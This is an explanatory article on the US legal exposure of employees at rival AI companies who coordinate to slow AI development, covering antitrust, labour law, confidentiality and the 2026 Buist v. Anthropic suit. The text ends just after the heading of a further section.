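# Legal exposure of AI company employees who coordinate across rival firms

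## What employees of rival AI companies do together, and which laws apply

Since 2024, employees of competing AI developers have acted together to limit or slow what their companies build, mostly by signing joint letters. Anyone considering joining them faces two legal questions, whether they can be sued and whether they can be fired. In the United States, different statutes govern these questions and different bodies decide them, so protection from a lawsuit does not imply protection from being fired. The following describes mainly US law and is not legal advice.

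Liability is the risk that someone will sue or prosecute a person for an act, or obtain a court order (an injunction) against it. Protection is a legal bar on an employer's dismissing or punishing someone for an act. Suppose two engineers at rival companies write to a senator together, asking for limits on the training of new models. An antitrust suit against them over the letter would almost certainly fail, but they could still lose their jobs. The constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers, so the engineers would need a specific statute to protect them from dismissal. California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, limits what employers may do about their staff's political activity, and federal labour law protects some kinds of joint action.

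An employee who acts unlawfully can usually be held liable for the act and also loses the protection of labour law. Labour law does not generally protect conduct that is illegal or that breaches a contract, a limit the Supreme Court stated in NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962).

Dismissal is probably the more likely harm, since an employer can dismiss someone without going to court. The harm can also be large, because dismissal usually stops shares from vesting, and a researcher on an H-1B work visa then has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, while the researchers said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's interests.

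### Joint actions from 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks (Platformer, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*). That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged California's governor to sign SB 1047, an AI safety bill that he then vetoed. In April 2025, nine former OpenAI employees were among more than 30 people who wrote to California's attorney general to oppose the company's plan to become a for-profit business (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

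The actions of 2026 were larger. In February, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed the We Will Not Be Divided letter, asking both managements to keep to Anthropic's limits on military AI (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) reports the count in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

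Other campaigns stayed inside one company. In late November 2025, over 1,000 Amazon employees published an open letter warning of the damage the company's AI could do to democracy, jobs and the earth (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). In April 2026, hundreds of AI researchers at Google asked their chief executive to refuse classified military work (Bloomberg, 2026, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*). In May, a petition at Meta against collecting employees' computer use as training data drew over 1,600 signatures (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push*). The same month, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions, a bid that involved around 1,000 workers (Fortune, 2026).

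A campaign within one company involves no agreement between competitors, so most antitrust concerns do not apply, but it raises the same question of whether employees can be dismissed for taking part. None of these actions was a refusal to work. The law is harder to predict when employees refuse to work than when they only ask for something.

### Six forms of coordination

Which laws apply depends heavily on what the employees do together. Six terms cover the range of these activities, and the examples use two invented rival labs, Alder and Birch.

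- A joint petition to government asks a legislature, an agency or another public body to act. Example: engineers at Alder and Birch write to Congress asking for a law that caps the computing power of training runs.
- A joint appeal to employers asks the signatories' own companies to do or refuse something and leaves the decision to each management. Example: staff of both labs publish a letter asking the two chief executives to postpone their next models until outside testers have examined them.
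- An exchange of information passes knowledge of one company's work or plans to people at another. Example: a researcher at Alder tells a friend at Birch that Alder's new model failed an internal safety test and that Alder will release it in March anyway.
- A conditional pledge to refuse work or resign is a promise that takes effect only if enough others make it. Example: researchers at Alder and Birch each promise to stop work on more capable models for six months once half the research staff of both labs have promised the same.
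- A coordinated stoppage is an actual refusal to work, by people at more than one company, under a common plan. Example: the training teams of Alder and Birch stay at home from the same Monday and announce that they will return when both labs adopt a safety standard.
- An agreement that includes management has at least one party with the authority to commit a company. Example: Alder's head of research joins her staff's talks with Birch and promises that Alder will hold back its next model if Birch does too.

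A single campaign can involve several of these forms of coordination. Employees may send a letter to two chief executives, sign a pledge if the letter is ignored, and later stop work. Their legal position changes at each step, even if their aims and membership stay the same. An exchange of information can accompany any of the other forms, because people who organise across two companies have to talk to each other, and some of what they say will concern their work.

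This section separates the pledge from the stoppage because conspiracy law concerns the promise itself, even if the pledge never reaches its threshold and nothing changes at either lab. In Nash v. United States (1913), the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy under the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, needs no further act to carry it out. A prosecutor could therefore, in principle, proceed against a pledge that never took effect. A private plaintiff would have more trouble because they would have to show an injury. Nobody appears to have launched such a pledge at the AI labs so far, but people worried about AI risk have proposed one in some detail. It would include a public tally for each company, and signers could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave or a sabbatical, or by switching to safety work.

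Agreements that include management have come closest to happening, and some public officials have encouraged them. On 3 September 2026 five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to establish a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) argued that coordinated pacing is likely the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. Nine days later Anthropic's chief executive published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the heads of three rivals responded publicly in agreement the same day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The legislators' call has no legal force, so it does not exempt anyone from federal statutes, and an employee who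 helped to negotiate such a framework could not rely on the call as a defence.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade, meaning an agreement that limits competition. The Supreme Court held in Standard Oil v. United States (1911) that the section covers only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would outlaw many ordinary contracts, such as a firm's promise to sell its whole output to one buyer, which restrains its trade with all the others.

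Courts have two main ways of deciding what is unreasonable. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their reasons or effects. If Alder and Birch agree on the price of a subscription, a court will not consider evidence that the price was fair. Under the rule of reason, which governs most other agreements, courts weigh harm to competition against benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition in some market. The defendants can respond by showing a benefit, such as a product that neither could have made alone, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the case. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff needs to prove little more than the agreement. Cases under the rule of reason can take years of expert evidence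 about markets, and plaintiffs lose most of them.

An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to produce, develop or release less than they otherwise would. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) calls such agreements the paradigm of what antitrust law seeks to prohibit, and warns that a court would hold a coordinated pause in AI development illegal per se if it saw the pause as an output restriction. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to slow down does not violate it.

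Felstead writes about agreements between companies. Whether the same reasoning extends to their employees depends partly on who counts as a party to the agreement, and partly on two doctrines that exclude some conduct from antitrust law. The labour exemption, which comes from statutes and case law, excludes workers' joint action only if there is a labour dispute, meaning a controversy over terms or conditions of employment. Petitioning immunity, also called Noerr-Pennington after two Supreme Court cases of the 1960s, covers joint efforts to influence government. Either doctrine can defeat an antitrust suit, but these doctrines don't stop an employer from dismissing employees.

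### Employment at will and the labour statutes

Employment is at will by default in every American state except Montana, which means that either the employer or the employee may end the job at any time, for any reason or none. A contract can override this default, for instance by promising a fixed term or dismissal only for cause. Statutes also make exceptions, such as bans on firing people for their race or for reporting certain violations of law. Where no exception applies, a company can fire employees for signing a lawful open letter.

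The rule also leaves employees free to quit. A researcher who resigns from Alder over its safety record breaks no law, and neither does one at Birch who resigns the next day for similar reasons. It is less clear whether they break the law if they promised each other beforehand to resign.

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 is the main exception to employment at will for employees who act together. It gives employees the right to engage in concerted activities for mutual aid or protection, and a companion provision forbids employers to interfere with that right, including by firing employees who exercise it. Joint action that qualifies is called protected concerted activity. Employees do not need a union to be protected. For example, section 7 covers two colleagues who complain together about a dangerous machine.

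The National Labor Relations Act may not protect AI researchers who act together, for two reasons. First, it excludes supervisors, roughly those who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf, and the courts have also excluded managers who make company policy. Many senior research staff might fall into one of these groups. Second, the activity has to bear on the participants' interests as employees. A demand for shorter hours plainly does, but a demand that the company train less capable models for the public's sake may not. Much of the argument over protection is about how close a connection to working life the law requires.

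Since 1947 the same Act has also forbidden secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one employer to stop dealing with another or to put pressure on it. Alder staff who strike against Alder over their own working conditions are in a primary dispute, which the ban does not cover. If a union called a strike at a company that rents computers to Birch, so that the company would cut Birch off, that would be a secondary boycott. The ban matters to AI employees because a plan to slow the whole industry will eventually involve pressure on a company other than the participants' own.

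### Confidentiality contracts and trade secrets

In a confidentiality contract, an employee promises to keep certain information private. AI companies commonly require one as a condition of the job. Depending on its wording, the contract may cover release dates, internal test results or staffing plans. An employee who breaches it can be dismissed and sued.

Trade secret law applies even if no one signed an agreement. A trade secret is information, such as an unpublished training method, that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state statutes prohibit improperly acquiring, disclosing or using such information. A recipient may also be liable if she knew or had reason to know that the information was acquired or disclosed improperly. In the example of the failed safety test, Alder could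 therefore investigate both its own researcher and the friend at Birch.

An exchange like this can also raise a Sherman Act problem, separate from any secrecy issue. When competitors learn each other's future plans, a court may treat the exchange as evidence of an agreement between them, and sometimes as an unreasonable restraint of trade in itself.

### Who enforces these laws, and against whom

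| Law | Who can bring a case | Against whom | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1 of the Sherman Act | Justice Department, state attorneys general, and people or businesses that the restraint has injured | Companies and individuals | Injunctions and damages; fines and prison in criminal cases |
| Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act | National Labor Relations Board, after someone files a charge | The employer | Reinstatement and back pay |
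| Ban on secondary boycotts | The same Board, and companies that suffer losses | Labour organisations and their agents | Injunctions, and damages for actual losses |
| Confidentiality contract | The company to which the employee made the promise | The employee who signed | Injunctions and damages |
| Trade secret law | The owner of the secret; the Justice Department in criminal cases | Anyone who improperly takes, discloses or uses it | Injunctions and damages; fines and prison in criminal cases |

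Employment at will has no row because nobody needs to enforce it. The employer dismisses the employee, who then has to find a law that forbids the dismissal and start a case. Under section 7, the employee has to file a charge with the Labor Board within six months. The Board's general counsel then decides whether to prosecute, and if the general counsel declines, the employee cannot take the same claim to court.

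Antitrust cases carry the largest sums. A successful private plaintiff receives three times the actual damage, and each member of a conspiracy is liable for the whole amount, so an individual defendant's exposure does not depend on her salary or the size of her part. An individual criminally convicted under section 1 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Prosecutors have long kept criminal charges mainly for secret price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, and a prosecution over an open letter looks very unlikely. Still, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April 2026 that "people and companies" in AI should not violate the rules on information-sharing and collaboration. The Federal Trade Commission can also challenge many of the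 same agreements under its own statute. A lenient federal administration would not remove the risk because, as Felstead notes, federal enforcement decisions do not bind the state attorneys general, and private class actions can follow whatever the government does.

AI companies already sue each other over trade secrets, and they also sue individuals. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it poached employees and encouraged them to take secrets, and separately sued a former engineer who had intended to join OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in February 2026, with leave to amend, because the complaint identified eight departing employees but no misconduct by OpenAI itself, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

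### The lack of a direct precedent

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether employees of AI companies may coordinate to limit development. The nearest case began on 18 September 2026, when four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. According to Huamani, their complaint alleges that the chief executives' exchange of 12 September was an illegal agreement to slow down, and traces its beginnings to the July statement that employees had signed. The suit is against companies, but it shows that a plaintiff can use signatories' words as evidence against their employer. Lawyers could also call signatories as witnesses.

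AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An exemption written for companies would not necessarily cover an agreement among their employees, and it would not protect them from being fired.

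Lawyers who advise employees therefore have to argue from older cases about unions, professional associations and political boycotts. In most of those cases, the participants wanted higher pay, higher prices or a change in public policy. It is hard to apply them to workers who want their own industry to make less of its product because they fear it may harm other people.

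## The view that agreeing to slow development breaks antitrust law

People who hold this view say that a coordinated slowdown breaks antitrust law even if the participants mean well. They argue that rivals must each decide for themselves how much to make and how quickly to improve it, and that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide together that competition has become too dangerous. If Alder and Birch stop training new models for six months because they promised each other they would, their customers lose the benefit of competition between them, much as they would if the two had agreed on a price. On this view, employees who cause the same halt by jointly withholding their work would also be restraining trade.

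A plaintiff under section 1 has to prove that separate parties made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade between the states. The interstate part is easy to prove against companies that sell online. A private plaintiff also has to show a loss caused by the reduction in competition. For AI, most of the dispute is about what counts as an agreement and which restraints a court will excuse.

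### What counts as an agreement

An agreement needs no contract or signature. In American Tobacco v. United States (1946), the Supreme Court required only a common design or a meeting of minds, which a jury may infer from conduct. Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939) is closer to a public campaign. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose terms on rival cinemas, including a minimum evening ticket price of 25 cents. Nobody could show that the distributors had discussed the letter with one another. The Court still found a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the others had the same proposal and that the plan needed all of them.

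A conditional pledge has the same structure. Each promise depends on the others, and every signer knows that the others have read the same text. The signers of a public pledge would also have published their common plan, so the government would not have to infer it the way it did in 1939.

Independent decisions are lawful even when they coincide, as the Court held in Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount (1954). If Birch sees Alder postpone a model and then postpones its own, perhaps because the pressure to ship has eased, the two have not made an agreement. People who favour slowing down therefore reply that much of what they want is possible without a deal. Each lab can publish the test results that would make it stop, watch whether its rivals stop, and match them. Likewise, a researcher at Birch who reads about resignations at Alder and decides to resign too has not joined a conspiracy.

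This reply is sound, but it does little to protect anyone who publicly invites rivals to join in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use its own statute against an invitation even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 it obtained a settlement from Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had signaled on a call with investors how the company and its only competitor could end a price war.

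Courts also ask whether the conduct would have made sense for a company acting alone. A lab that pauses by itself gives up its lead, so a pause that several labs begin together looks like the result of an agreement. Advocates of a pause have made much of this argument themselves. A plaintiff could quote Anthropic, which, according to Felstead, wrote in 2026 that a pause by one lab would only change who is in front, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

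### Why a promise to build less looks like an output restriction

The leading case on limits to output is NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which governs American college sport, limited how many football games the networks could televise and let no team appear more than six times in two seasons. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia had popular teams and wanted to sell more games, so they sued, and they won. Felstead relies on the Court's statement that agreements among competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to harm competition.

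The Court used the rule of reason instead of the per se rule because college teams cannot play one another without agreeing on rules and schedules. It still struck down the NCAA's plan, since viewers got fewer games than an open market would have offered and broadcasters paid more for them. An AI pause has a weaker claim to the rule of reason, because labs can sell their products without any agreement among themselves.

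An agreement to improve a product more slowly can restrain trade even if sales stay the same. The Justice Department took this position in 1969, when it sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest American carmakers. It alleged that they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The defendants settled within the year without admitting anything, so no court decided which legal test applied. Unlike the carmakers, who allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, people proposing an AI pause want to hold back one that they think endangers it. A judge might be more sympathetic to a pause for that reason, but the text of section 1 of the Sherman Act makes no exception for it.

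The best argument against applying the per se rule to safety pauses is that courts reserve it for restraints they know well, a limit the Supreme Court repeated in Leegin v. PSKS (2007). Courts have no experience with such pauses. They also tend to judge joint safety standards, such as a trade body's requirement that cables pass a fire test, under the rule of reason. An agreement not to release any model that fails a named test resembles such a standard, but a six-month halt to all training looks much more like a cap on output.

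### Safety as a defence

Escaping the per se rule would help the defendants less than usual because of National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competitive bidding would produce cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, a defendant may argue that a restraint improves competition, but not that competition itself is harmful.

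In its opinion, the Court said that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute, and that anyone who thinks an industry needs one should ask Congress. In NCAA v. Alston (2021), a unanimous Court repeated that a restraint gets no special exemption for being socially important. Researchers who say that commercial rivalry makes labs skimp on safety are making nearly the same argument as the engineers, even if their evidence is much stronger.

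Felstead sees some merit in the reply that advanced AI is different because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. Someone who commissions a bridge can pay more for a careful engineer, but a bystander has no such choice about AI. He thinks a court might therefore look more favorably on a monitored pause triggered by a failed test.

Some case law lets courts weigh social benefits. In United States v. Brown University (1993), a federal appeals court reviewed an agreement by the Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to offer the same financial aid to a student they had all admitted. The court ordered a full inquiry under the rule of reason, in which the universities' aim of opening places to poorer students could count, partly because it might also widen consumers' choice. AI labs could similarly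 defend an agreement on joint testing by arguing that buyers want models they can trust and that the testing gives them a better product. This argument would be much harder to make for a pledge whose stated purpose is to keep models less capable.

### The trial lawyers' boycott

FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) is the closest Supreme Court precedent for a joint refusal to work by professionals who thought their cause was good. Washington, DC, paid private lawyers to defend people who could not afford a lawyer, at rates dating from 1970 of $30 an hour in court and $20 an hour outside it. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for the work, but about 100 regulars did most of it and earned nearly all their income from it. Bar groups had complained about the rates since 1975, and a bill to raise them had failed.

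In August 1983 the mayor told the lawyers' association that he sympathised but had no money. The lawyers formed a strike committee of eight, which set a target of $55 in court and $45 outside. On 11 August about 100 lawyers met and resolved to take no new cases after 6 September unless the city had passed a rise by then. Most signed a statement saying they would stop. At the deadline, about 90 per cent of the regulars refused new assignments.

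Within ten days, senior figures in the city's courts believed the system was close to collapse. The mayor offered to raise the rate to $35 for all work immediately and to support the full demand later. The lawyers voted to accept on 19 September, the city council passed the rise the next day, and the regulars were taking cases again on 21 September.

The FTC then brought a case against the association and four of its officers. It sought only an order forbidding another boycott, not damages. The lawyers argued that the boycott was protected by their right to free speech, and that better pay would mean better defence for the poor. An appeals court partly agreed, ruling that because the boycott carried a political message, the FTC had to prove that the lawyers had real market power.

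The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It assumed for the sake of argument that the old rates were too low and that the increase had improved the defence of poor clients, but it still held the boycott illegal per se. Six justices required no proof of market power and compared the per se rule to speeding laws, which apply even to skilled drivers. The lawyers had cited NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware (1982), in which the Court protected a boycott of white merchants by Black residents of a Mississippi county. The Court answered that those residents had sought equal rights, whereas the lawyers' immediate aim was to raise their own pay. It added that the lawyers had been free to publicise their cause and lobby the city, and that only their joint refusal to work was illegal.

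The case closely resembles a conditional pledge by AI researchers. The lawyers promised in writing to withhold skilled work from a set date unless others met their terms, they believed that third parties would benefit, and a regulator pursued the organisers by name. But the case differs in two large ways. First, the lawyers were independent practitioners selling services to a public buyer, so they could not use the labour exemption, which might cover AI researchers as employees. Second, the lawyers wanted money. The opinion relies heavily on that fact, so it is somewhat unclear how the Court would treat people who refuse work and ask for nothing for themselves.

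AI employees may have trouble showing that they have no financial motive. Many hold shares in their companies, and a plaintiff could argue that an industry-wide slowdown protects the value of those shares by sparing each company the cost of the race. This defence also conflicts with the labour-dispute defence. Asking for better terms of employment helps to establish a labour dispute, but it also makes the action look more like the lawyers' boycott. A pledge concerned only with public safety could be weak on both defences, because it asks for no employment terms and its signatories may still hold shares.

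### How the design of a pause changes the risk

Felstead's analysis of company pauses starts from a scheme that researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under this scheme, developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails these tests, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers then investigate the danger and resume work once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

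The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. Felstead sees little risk if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, because there is no agreement, but he also sees little effect. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on large training runs. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. For employees, the nearest equivalent is a joint appeal to their employers, which also leaves the decision to each company's management.

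Felstead considers a formal agreement to pause the riskiest option, because the parties commit themselves to supply less. A design with intermediate risk has each lab sign a separate contract with the same outside auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible, but one lab's failed test would still halt another lab's work, so the contracts would operate much like a single agreement. Employees might copy the design by making their promises separately to an outside group that counts them. The cinema case suggests that this would not help much if everyone knew what the others had promised.

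Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work would also prove it in court. Participants need firm commitments, a duty to notify one another, a way to verify compliance and some penalty for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these to establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are. The same is true of pledges among employees. A pledge with a threshold, a start date and a public count might stop work, but it would be easy to prove. Employees could safely sign a vague statement of concern, but it wouldn't commit them to anything.

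He also expects the law to deter companies however a court might eventually rule, since a lab's lawyers have to consider the years of litigation before any ruling. An earlier and longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), made the same point about milder measures, such as joint safety testing and pooling resources. An individual has even less reason than a company to want to be the test case.

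### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit to put this view before a court is Buist v. Anthropic PBC, filed against four AI companies on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California who each pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that subscriptions are worth less as a result. They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

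The complaint alleges that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The alleged proposal is the essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. The alleged acceptance came the same day, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed agreement. Altman later said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

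Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The plaintiffs argue that asking for a waiver shows the companies understood the conduct as coordination, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The same reasoning could be used against employees. If organisers write to one another that a pledge might be illegal and then launch it, a plaintiff could cite those messages as evidence of intent. It is safer to raise such a worry in confidence with a lawyer.

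The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety, so he objects to the companies making safety decisions among themselves. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

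That concession matters for the employees who signed the July statement. Eastman (2026), in *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, notes that the plaintiffs say the coordination began months before September, and Huamani's report on the complaint links its start to the statement. But the statement asked the government to act, which the plaintiffs say they accept and which petitioning immunity probably covers. The plaintiffs therefore seem to use the statement as background to the alleged agreement. The suit names no one as a defendant for signing it.

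The complaint must first pass the test in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), where telephone and internet subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They pointed to the companies' parallel behaviour and to one chief executive's remark that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, holding that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct does not meet this test if it could equally well be explained by each company acting in its own interest.

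The Buist plaintiffs can point to a proposal addressed to rivals, agreement from those rivals within a day and an admission of earlier talks, all of which are stronger evidence than a remark in an interview. The defendants can still answer that agreeing with an essay is not a commitment to do anything. The public exchange seems to have set no training limit or release date, and talks about safety may have covered only testing methods. The case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the case against the other defendants because Lehane did not name it among the companies OpenAI had been working with.

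Injury is probably the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. They sued six days after the essay appeared, when they were paying the same price for the same service as before. To win damages, they would have to show how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement and put a price on the difference. Courts hearing Californian cases have been strict about remote losses. After the carmakers settled in 1969, farmers sued them over crops damaged by smog. In 1973 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the farmers could not recover damages because they were too far removed from the market in which the carmakers had allegedly restrained competition. The subscribers, unlike the farmers, are customers in the market where the alleged restraint occurred. An injunction would be easier to obtain than damages, since the law requires only a threatened loss.

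The court does not appear to have decided yet whether the case may proceed. If it proceeds, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages from the four companies, including employees' messages about the July statement.

### What an individual could face

The FTC's case against the trial lawyers shows that enforcers can name individuals, and that they may target organisers rather than those who only signed. State attorneys general can bring cases as well as the Justice Department and the FTC, and can seek treble damages on behalf of their states' residents. Many states also have their own antitrust statutes, and California's provides for prison terms.

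In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent as well as an unlawful agreement. Prosecutors can usually prove intent by showing that the defendant knew the agreement's likely effects. The basic maximum fine is $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company, but a court can raise it to twice the gain or loss that the crime caused. Prosecutors have five years to bring a case and private plaintiffs have four.

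In civil cases, several rules combine to put an individual at risk of owing large sums. If a stoppage by staff at Alder and Birch causes $10 million in provable losses, trebling raises the damages to $30 million, and every participant is liable for the whole amount. If all the defendants but one settle for a total of $6 million, the last one owes the remaining $24 million and the plaintiffs' legal fees. She cannot make the others pay part of this, because the Supreme Court held in Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right to contribution. These rules put great pressure on defendants to settle early, even those with a good defence.

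Plaintiffs mostly sue defendants who can pay, so they are unlikely to sue ordinary researchers. The employer is the most plausible exception. A stoppage deprives the company of labour, so its injury is more direct than its customers' and easier to prove. It might also want an injunction more than money. California requires employers to cover legal costs that employees incur in doing their jobs, but someone who joins a stoppage against her employer's wishes is not doing her job, so she would probably have to pay for her own lawyer.

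### The request for an exemption

In Professional Engineers, the Supreme Court told people who think competition is dangerous in their industry to ask Congress, and AI companies have done so. Accounts differ on how much they requested. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss certain safety issues without a lawsuit, while Law360 describes a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Such an exemption would allow labs to agree to build less, which is the conduct that section 1 most clearly forbids.

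FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded on 15 September 2026. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he gave his remarks as a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He objected to requests for new regulations combined with an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would make it harder for other companies to enter the market, while the exemption would free established companies from competing with each other, so "everyone should be deeply suspicious". The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief had also warned in April that the rules on collaboration apply to AI companies and to the people in them.

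Critics outside the government have been harsher. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, though they accept that safety talks should happen and propose a way to structure them. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, has criticised voluntary self-policing more generally as a repeat of the mistake made with social media.

Khan was speaking about a voluntary accord that AI leaders signed at the White House on 29 September. According to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), President Trump described it as "morally" binding. White House encouragement gives the signatories no antitrust defence. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that official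 approval without a statute conferred no immunity.

A state can sometimes shield private conduct from federal antitrust law, but it has to do more than call for cooperation. Under California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum (1980), the state must clearly adopt the restraint as its policy and actively supervise it. The joint statement by five state legislators in September does neither. A state law that set the pace of development and required an agency to check compliance might qualify.

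Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill earlier in 2026. According to the Congressional Record, Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, submitted an amendment to that bill. The exemption may be connected with their amendment. No exemption appears to have become law.

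The agencies could also reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors, and they have since opened a joint inquiry into replacing them. Felstead reports that several respondents asked for room for safety work. He wants new guidelines to specify when a pause would fall under the rule of reason, but he opposes any general exemption for AI labs. Guidelines would not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

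Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Companies can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it would challenge a plan. The Defense Production Act also gives participants an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and oversees. Both routes suit companies with a detailed plan and official support, but employees organising against their managers' wishes are unlikely to have either.

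### Whether any of this relief would cover employees

The proposals concern companies. An employee who joined authorised safety talks for Alder would probably share Alder's protection, but a group of Alder and Birch researchers who agreed among themselves to stop work would be acting for neither company. Whether they were protected would depend on the wording of the statute.

How far a new antitrust exemption would protect employees depends on its wording. An essay in Lawfare suggests modelling one on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That exemption expressly includes the officers, employees and agents of private organisations, but it covers only exchanges of information and help against cyber threats. It expressly excludes boycotts and exchanges about future competitive plans. A copy of it for AI safety might protect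 a researcher who warned a rival lab about a dangerous capability, but it would not protect a pledge to refuse work.

A legal duty to stop would do more for employees than an antitrust exemption. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to halt at a given level of capability, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. Researchers who jointly refused to work past that point would be refusing to break the law, and California has allowed employees to sue if they are fired for such a refusal since Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield (1980). In that case, an oil company had allegedly fired a man for declining to help fix petrol prices.

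## The view that workers' joint action is exempt from antitrust law

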